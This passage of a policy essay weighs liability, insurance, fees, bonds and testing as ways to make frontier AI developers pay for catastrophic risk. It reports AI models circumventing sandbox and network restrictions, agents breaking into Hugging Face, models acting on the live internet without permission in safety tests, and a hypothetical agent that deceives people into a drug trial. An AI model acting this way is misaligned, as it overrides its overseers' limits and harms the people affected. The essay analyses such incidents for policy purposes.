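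**Sincere concern.** Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at between 10% and 25%, according to Nolan. Someone who believes that has a strong reason to slow down whatever the law says. But he already believed the risk was serious before the summer, so concern alone doesn't explain the timing of the pauses. The breaches may have convinced people inside the companies that the danger was closer.

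These motives overlap, and both companies faced most of them at once. Researchers would have a better comparison if one developer faced a large penalty and the others didn't. They could also see whether a developer still pauses when its competitors don't.

### What Anthropic told investors about a catastrophe

Anthropic published its S-1 on October 26, 2026, with about 94 pages on risks to the business. It warned investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that people harmed by its models could sue, and that it might not have enough insurance. The entire insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover a catastrophic AI incident, the company says in a passage quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Anthropic could therefore face "potentially significant uninsured losses", according to the filing as quoted in National Law Review's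 *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*.

That is close to saying the company could become judgment-proof. Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle* reports that insurers who specialize in AI think the largest developers' liabilities could reach tens or even hundreds of billions of dollars, and that some industry officials want the US government to provide a liability backstop.

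Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, complains that Anthropic said little about the risks to everyone else and proposes a second document for the public. The filing, called an S-1, exists to inform people who might buy shares, so harm to others belongs in it mainly when it could reduce the value of those shares. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic also played down the danger to sound like a normal company.

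Investors who bought shares after reading Anthropic's warnings will find it harder to claim that the company misled them, but victims of a later accident could use the same warnings to show that it had foreseen the danger. Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures* quotes the company's disclosure that models had been "circumventing network and sandbox restrictions".

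Investors bought the shares anyway. Anthropic sold them at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and trading opened at $111.50. Buyers may have thought a catastrophe unlikely. They also knew that the most they could lose was what they had paid, however much harm the company did.

The filing gives a rough idea of what victims could collect. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and its November share sales added about $105 billion. But it had committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases. If a $1 trillion disaster bankrupted the company, suppliers could claim for the broken contracts and would usually share the remaining money with the victims. If the company still had all $237 billion and suppliers could claim half of what it had promised them, victims would get about $164 billion, or 16% of their losses.

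## Charging for risk before a catastrophe

Even a developer with as much cash as Anthropic could repay only a fraction of the losses from a $1 trillion disaster. A government could instead collect money before a disaster happens. Suppose it charged the developer in the worked example a yearly fee equal to the average yearly harm from its system, and the developer owed no damages if a disaster occurred.

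| Safety program | Yearly price | Yearly fee | Total cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $10 billion | $10 billion |
| Basic | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | $5.4 billion |
| Full | $2 billion | $1 billion | $3 billion |

The company's costs now match society's, so it chooses the full program. It would make the same choice even if its owners were certain of a rescue, because a rescue doesn't return the fees they already paid.

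The fee doesn't have to be exact. The full program remains the developer's cheapest option as long as the government's estimates are at least 40% of the true risks. If the estimates are too high, the developer still chooses the full program but may shut down a system that was worth running.

It matters more whether the government can see what the developer is doing. If the fee were $5 billion whichever program the developer ran, it would save money by running none. Owners of fuel tanks in Illinois likewise couldn't lower their flat fee by preventing leaks. If the government took the developer's word, the developer could claim to run the full program, run nothing and pay $1 billion a year instead of $3 billion. If inspectors had an even chance of catching that lie each year, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion to make lying unprofitable.

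The fees would make a disaster less likely, but the public would still bear nearly all of the loss if one happened. At $1 billion a year, the government would need 1,000 years to save $1 trillion.

### A state promise with a price

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout proposes that the government promise to pay for AI disasters and charge developers for the promise. Any developer that used more than a certain amount of computing power to train a model would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. A government agency would estimate how much harm each kind of disaster would do. Experts, including the developers, would estimate how likely each kind was in a regular survey.

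Nobody can check these estimates against disasters that haven't happened, so Trout needs another way to reward honest answers. He chooses the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Dražen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method gives a bonus for answers that are more common than the experts predicted. For example, if 45% of the experts say that a model has more than a 1% chance of causing a disaster, but the group's average prediction was 30%, everyone who gave that answer gets a bonus.

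This method rewards honesty because people tend to treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. An expert who believes the risk is high should expect "high" to be a more common answer than the average respondent predicts, so giving that answer should pay best if most of the others are honest too. But honest experts can all make the same mistake, and the method would pay them for it. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing.

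Developers would also have a reason to report low risks, because doing so would reduce their fees. Trout suggests ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee, and surveying mostly independent experts. A developer might then exaggerate the risks to raise its rivals' fees.

A bigger weakness is that Trout recommends basing the fee on effective computing power, which is the computing power used in training, adjusted for the efficiency of the method. Two developers with equally large models could then pay the same fee even if one ran the full safety program and the other ran none. Trout makes a similar criticism of the fees that American nuclear operators used to pay for government indemnity, which depended only on a plant's power output. He also mentions individual fees, so the survey could cover each developer's precautions, but the experts would have to know what those were.

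Trout argues that governments are exposed to these losses anyway, since they can't credibly refuse to help victims or a critical industry. If the fee depended on each developer's precautions, careless developers would pay more for that help. If it depended only on the size of the model, the government would be formally committing to help without charging reckless developers more. Under a fee based only on size, the developer in the worked example would owe no damages and could not lower its fee by being careful, so it would drop even the basic program.

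Trout would use some of the fees to add to developers' own contributions to safety research. To set a project's total funding, a formula adds up the square roots of the contributions and squares the result. If five developers each gave $1 million, the project would receive $25 million, of which the government would pay $20 million. If one developer gave $5 million alone, the government would add nothing. The formula favors research that several developers find useful, though a developer could cheat by splitting its contribution among partners.

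### Damages up to a point, then a tax

After the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, W. Kip Viscusi and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in *Deterring and Compensating Oil-Spill Catastrophes* (2011) that a company be strictly liable for harm up to the amount it can pay from its assets and insurance. It would also pay a yearly tax equal to the expected harm above that amount.

The developer in the worked example would owe damages for the first $100 billion of a disaster and pay tax on the risk of the other $900 billion. The tax would be $9 billion a year with no program, $4.5 billion with the basic one and $0.9 billion with the full one. Adding the expected damages and the price of each program gives totals of $10 billion, $5.4 billion and $3 billion, the same as before.

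If the owners were certain of a rescue, they would ignore the damages but still owe the tax. Their costs would be $9 billion, $4.9 billion and $2.9 billion, so they would still choose the full program. They would also gain less by moving assets out of victims' reach, because the tax would then apply to more of the harm.

The government would still have to estimate the chance of the worst disasters, which is the hardest part. If it could not tell which program the developer was running, the tax would fail in the same way as a flat fee.

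### Compulsory insurance and minimum assets

The government could instead require developers to buy liability insurance and let private insurers set the price. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) finds that such a requirement tends to improve care when insurers can observe it and to weaken care when they cannot. Even if insurers can observe care, the developer in the worked example chooses the full program only if it has more than $400 billion of fairly priced cover.

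If the insurer can't tell the programs apart, it has to charge the same premium for all of them. A fully insured developer then saves $400 million a year by dropping the basic program, which it would have kept if it had no insurance. The insurer could prevent that by making the developer pay the first $80 billion of any loss, but the developer still would not choose the full program.

A law could also require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. Owners with $400 billion of collectable assets to lose would choose the full program even without an insurer watching them. But Shavell points out that such rules may keep out worthwhile companies that have little money. Anthropic had about $237 billion in cash after its share sale, so it might not have qualified. A minimum also doesn't stop an expected rescue from weakening the owners' incentives. If they thought a rescue was 60% likely,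 they would need $1 trillion at stake to make the same choice.

Shavell's model is about precautions that make an accident less likely. Kim and Koh's *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals* studies precautions that make an accident less severe, and finds that it can be best to ban the activity for anyone who couldn't pay for the harm. This result is relevant to containment systems for AI, because a developer with $100 billion has no financial reason to reduce a $1 trillion disaster to $500 billion.

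Compulsory insurance also depends on the insurer being able to pay. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion. An insurer that had promised $400 billion in coverage might expect the government to rescue it, as the Federal Reserve rescued AIG in 2008. It could then charge too low a premium, and the developer would benefit from the expected rescue.

### What insurers offered in 2026

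Nobody sells insurance on this scale. Hindustan Times reports that the reinsurer Munich Re covers errors by AI models up to $50 million. It also reports that the head of Testudo, an AI insurer, said the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that no such cover exists.

OpenAI reportedly has up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. For the developer in the worked example, moving from no program to the basic one would cost $400 million but reduce a fair premium for $300 million of cover by only $1.5 million a year.

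Insurers have also been preparing to remove AI coverage from ordinary business policies. CSIS counts more than 60 property and casualty insurers that applied in 2026 to exclude AI, and says state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests by April. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a business could lose coverage for a claim just because someone accused it of using AI.

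These exclusions mostly affect businesses that use AI, but they could also affect developers, because people harmed by an uninsured business have more reason to sue the company that made the model. OpenAI's standard contract limits what it owes a business customer to the previous 12 months' fees, but that limit doesn't bind an injured person who never agreed to the contract.

Some experts think insurance will catch up. CSIS cites law professors Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who argued in May 2026 that fears about insuring AI would prove exaggerated, since existing policies were already paying some claims. Trout and colleagues think cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars by 2030 if insurers share data and test systems. Even $4 billion would be only 1% of the cover required in the worked example. For the worst disasters, Trout and colleagues suggest other arrangements,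 including government backstops.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a federal backstop but wait for better data on losses before starting it. Coverage would be layered, much as it is under the Price-Anderson Act. CSIS cites a sketch with about $500 million of private insurance, then an industry pool in the low tens of billions, with the government paying for losses above that. It wants public money to come last so that developers keep a financial reason to prevent disasters.

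The strength of that reason depends on details that CSIS leaves open. Suppose five developers split a $20 billion pool equally. If a developer owed nothing else, its owners would lose about $4 billion in a disaster instead of $100 billion, and they would drop the basic program. If the government took everything the developer owned before spending public money, the owners would still have $100 billion at stake. CSIS doesn't say which rule would apply, and it sets no fee for the federal layer. A backstop that neither charged developers according to their risk nor collected their assets would only commit the government by law to rescuing them.

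A promise to cover losses can make developers less careful, and so make a disaster more likely, before anyone files a claim. CSIS says that a backstop would cost nothing if it were never needed, but that doesn't account for this added risk.

### Using small accidents to charge for large ones

Gabriel Weil would charge developers for catastrophic risk after a small accident, one whose damages they could afford to pay. In the AXRP interview, he gives the example of an AI system that runs a trial of a risky new drug. It can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or pressures people into taking part, and some of them become ill and sue. The developer can compensate them, but its system has shown that it will deceive people, which might have led to much worse harm. Weil would add punitive damages for the disasters that the developer risked.

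Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for the amount each victim would receive:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

S is the victim's punitive damages, and N is the expected harm from disasters so large that no one could collect damages for them. CP is the victim's ordinary damages, and CT is the total ordinary damages that the developer should have expected. EP measures how much preventing this kind of injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe, and EA is the average of that measure across all the injuries. EP would be 1 if a precaution that halved these injuries also halved the risk of catastrophe, and 0.2 if it reduced that risk by only 10%.

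Suppose the developer in the worked example runs the basic program. A disaster would do $900 billion of harm that the developer couldn't pay for, and the yearly chance is 0.5%, so N is $4.5 billion. Suppose there is also a 10% chance each year of a smaller accident that does $1 million of harm to each of 500 people. Expected ordinary damages are $50 million a year. If the injuries are equally good signs of catastrophic risk, each victim receives $90 million in punitive damages, for a total of $45 billion. With a 10% chance of owing that total, the developer expects to pay $4.5 billion a year in punitive damages, the same as under Viscusi and Zeckhauser's tax.

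A court would have to be careful how it measured CT. Weil defines it as expected harm but later suggests measuring the harm the system actually did. In this example, using actual harm would mean dividing by $500 million instead of $50 million. The total award would fall to $4.5 billion, and the developer would expect to pay only $450 million a year.

The developer could pay a $45 billion award without going bankrupt, so the government would have less reason to step in. A jury would also have a real accident to study, while an agency setting a fee has to judge the risk in advance. The award could influence developers even before anyone sued, if they expected such cases.

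But in this example, each victim would receive $90 in punitive damages for every dollar of ordinary damages. The Supreme Court has said that few awards much above a single-digit ratio are constitutional. Judges also require malice or recklessness, and Weil doubts that they will drop this requirement without new legislation.

A developer might also spend mainly on preventing the small accidents that would expose it to these awards, and do little about the risk of catastrophe. The formula partly offsets this, because if the developer halves the small harms without reducing the larger risk, each remaining victim receives twice as much and the total awarded stays the same.

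That correction stops working when the award exceeds what the developer can pay. Suppose the developer reduces the yearly chance of a small accident from 10% to 1%. The formula would then give an award of $450 billion, but the developer can pay only $100 billion. Its expected yearly payment falls from $4.5 billion to $1 billion, even though a catastrophe is as likely as before. If it prevents all the small accidents, it pays nothing. Weil acknowledges that developers might fix the causes of small harms without solving the larger problem. In a post for the Institute for Law & AI, he accepts that liability has trouble with catastrophes that are unlikely to give any warning.

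Developers could also hide accidents. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of the agents' actions and $100 million worth of computing power for security work. According to CSIS, OpenAI has not agreed. A developer that faced punitive damages far larger than the harm it had caused would have even more reason to keep its logs private. State reporting rules would help only if officials found out about incidents that developers didn't report.

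Weil also wants developers of more dangerous models to carry more insurance, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*. Managers who don't believe in the risk might ignore the chance of a future damages award, but they wouldn't ignore an insurance premium.

### Insurance from rivals or investors

Dattani (2026), in *Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk*, written with Cristian Trout and Rune Kvist, proposes that frontier developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. It would enforce safety standards, review incidents and pay for shared research. (All three authors work for a firm that insures AI risks.)

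Suppose five developers with $100 billion each agree to cover one another's disasters with everything they have. When one of them moves from the basic program to the full one, the group's expected losses fall by $2 billion a year, which is more than the $1.6 billion the move costs. So the other four have good reason to insist on it.

A $1 trillion disaster would then bankrupt all five, and the government would find it much harder to let five developers fail than one. If the developers thought a rescue was more than 20% likely, the group's savings would no longer cover the cost of the full program. They could avoid failing together by limiting their promises to $20 billion each, but moving one developer to the full program would then save the group only $400 million a year.

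Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the industry. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) explains how they could work. Investors put money into a separate company, which keeps it in safe assets. The developer pays the investors a high rate of interest, and if a specified kind of disaster occurs, the money helps pay for the damage. The interest rate would depend partly on an independent index of the developer's safety practices.

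A bond has two advantages over a developer's promise to pay. The money is already there when the disaster happens, and rescuing the developer would not return it to the investors. The investors therefore have a reason to care about safety even if the developer's owners don't.

Investors would charge a lot for such an unfamiliar risk. AI Frontiers estimates that they would want 10% to 14% a year on a bond with a 2% expected yearly loss, or five to seven times that loss. This markup makes safety more valuable to the developer. If the markup were the same at every level of risk, $57 billion to $80 billion in bonds would make the full safety program worth its cost to the developer, compared with $400 billion of fairly priced insurance. But the market might start at only $350 million to $500 million for five developers combined, according to AI Frontiers. A developer that expected a rescue would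 have no reason to buy more coverage unless the law required it.

Someone also has to decide which disasters trigger a payout. Payment could wait until a court awards damages, but that might take years. Paying out after a measurable event, such as an AI system acquiring a certain amount of resources without permission, would release the money sooner but might not cover a disaster that happened in another way. Paying out when losses across the industry pass a certain total would avoid arguments over whose model was responsible, but careful developers would then pay for the failures of careless ones.

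The table compares the proposals.

| Proposal | Who sets the price | Who holds the money before a disaster | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| State indemnity | The government, using a survey of experts | The government, which has the fees but not the full amount it owes | The fee depends on the model's size, not the developer's care |
| Damages plus a tax | The government, for harm the developer can't pay for | The developer and the government | The government misjudges the chance of the worst disasters |
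| Compulsory insurance | Insurers | Insurers | They can't observe care, or can't pay |
| Minimum assets | Nobody, though the law sets the amount | The developer | The owners expect a rescue |
| Punitive damages for small accidents | Juries | The developer | The developer prevents or hides the small accidents only |
| Mutual insurer | The developers together | The developers | One disaster bankrupts them all |
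| Catastrophe bonds | Investors, using a safety index | A separate company | The bonds are too small or don't cover the disaster that happens |

### Would insurers make developers safer?

Several of these proposals need an insurer to watch developers closely. In *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz question how much insurers do to prevent harm. Trout summarizes the failures critics have found. For example, some insurers charge too little in order to win customers, and some help customers avoid liability by ticking boxes or hiding information.

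Cyber insurance is a discouraging precedent. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff that concluded that cyber insurers competed on price and asked too little about their customers' security. The insurers also paid ransoms, which may have helped finance more attacks.

Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that cyber insurers have improved. They now scan customers' systems continuously and have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. He accepts that insurance makes customers less careful by default, but thinks it can still reduce harm where companies already had too little reason to be careful. He thinks this is true of frontier developers.

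Trout would require insurance only for catastrophes, and would have a single specialist insurer or mutual provide it so that no competitor could win customers by scrutinizing them less. He would also stop developers from relying on captives, which are insurers they own. A captive's money comes from the developer, so no outsider has a reason to check the risk.

He also wants clearer rules on who is liable, because insurers save money by reducing claims, which doesn't always reduce harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers' lawyers have kept investigators from sharing their findings with the attacked company, to avoid creating evidence of negligence.

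Trout's best evidence that insurers can price a new danger comes from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers had estimated that a serious incident would happen about once in 400 years of running a reactor. The latest government report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years, and the insurers were much closer. But serious incidents are far more common than the worst disasters, and no comparable record exists for testing an insurer's estimate of a $1 trillion AI disaster.

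An insurer's effort probably also depends on how much it could lose. With $300 million of cover, the insurer saves an average of $1.2 million a year when the developer moves from the basic program to the full one, which would pay for only a few inspectors. With $400 billion of cover, it saves $1.6 billion a year. So Abraham and Schwarcz's doubts seem well founded for the policies that developers can buy today. Trout may be right about a much larger kind of insurance that nobody has sold yet.

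### Requiring precautions directly

The government could also require the full program. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compares this kind of regulation with lawsuits. Lawsuits work better when companies know more than regulators about their own risks, and they cost less to administer because courts act only after an accident. Regulation works better when companies couldn't pay for the harm or would often escape lawsuits.

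Frontier developers know more about their models than regulators do, but they couldn't pay for the worst disasters, and victims might struggle to prove who caused them. Inspecting frontier developers could also be fairly cheap, because there are only a few.

In *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, Weil (2024) disagrees with scholars who see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives. In the AXRP interview, he argues that regulators would have to know which precautions work, while liability leaves developers to find out. A fee has the same advantage. If the developer with the basic program found a way to halve the harm from any disaster, an accurate fee would fall by $2.5 billion a year. A rule written before anyone thought of that precaution would not require it. But a developer that can't pay or expects a rescue has no reason to prevent a disaster, even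 if it knows how.

CSIS describes a bipartisan draft bill in Congress that would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier to check their safety practices every six months. Developers could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. At the maximum rate, one violation that lasted all year would cost $365 million. If the developer in the worked example thought a rescue was 60% likely, that fine would make it keep the basic program. If it were certain of a rescue, it would save $400 million by dropping the program, so the fine would be slightly too small. It would then choose the full program only if it faced fines for six such violations at once.

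Weil objects that developers would choose and pay their own verifiers, much as banks shopped for favorable credit ratings before the 2008 crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a license, and that bills in two states would forbid their staff from holding shares in the companies they check. But a developer could still pick the most lenient licensed verifier. A regulator could prevent that by assigning verifiers itself. (Fathom, which paid for the CSIS report, developed the idea of licensed verifiers.)

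Testing and liability may work best together. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2023), by João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, models developers who don't know in advance how much harm a new algorithm will do to others. It finds that neither regulatory approval nor mandatory testing is enough alone. When testing costs little, combining it with liability comes close to the best outcome for society, even if developers can't pay for all the harm they cause.

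In the worked example, suppose mandatory testing prevented 80% of disasters, whichever program the developer ran. The developer would then drop the basic program, because it would expect to pay only $200 million a year in damages without it. Before counting the cost of the tests, the yearly cost to society would still fall from $5.4 billion to $2 billion. If the developer expected a rescue and already had no program, the cost would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. Combining testing with the basic program would be best, at $1.4 billion a year, also before test costs.

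That depends on tests finding most of the danger without causing any. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test. According to CSIS, the UK's AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic models had acted on the live internet without permission in 10 of 122 safety-test runs. A law that required more testing would also need rules for keeping the tests contained.
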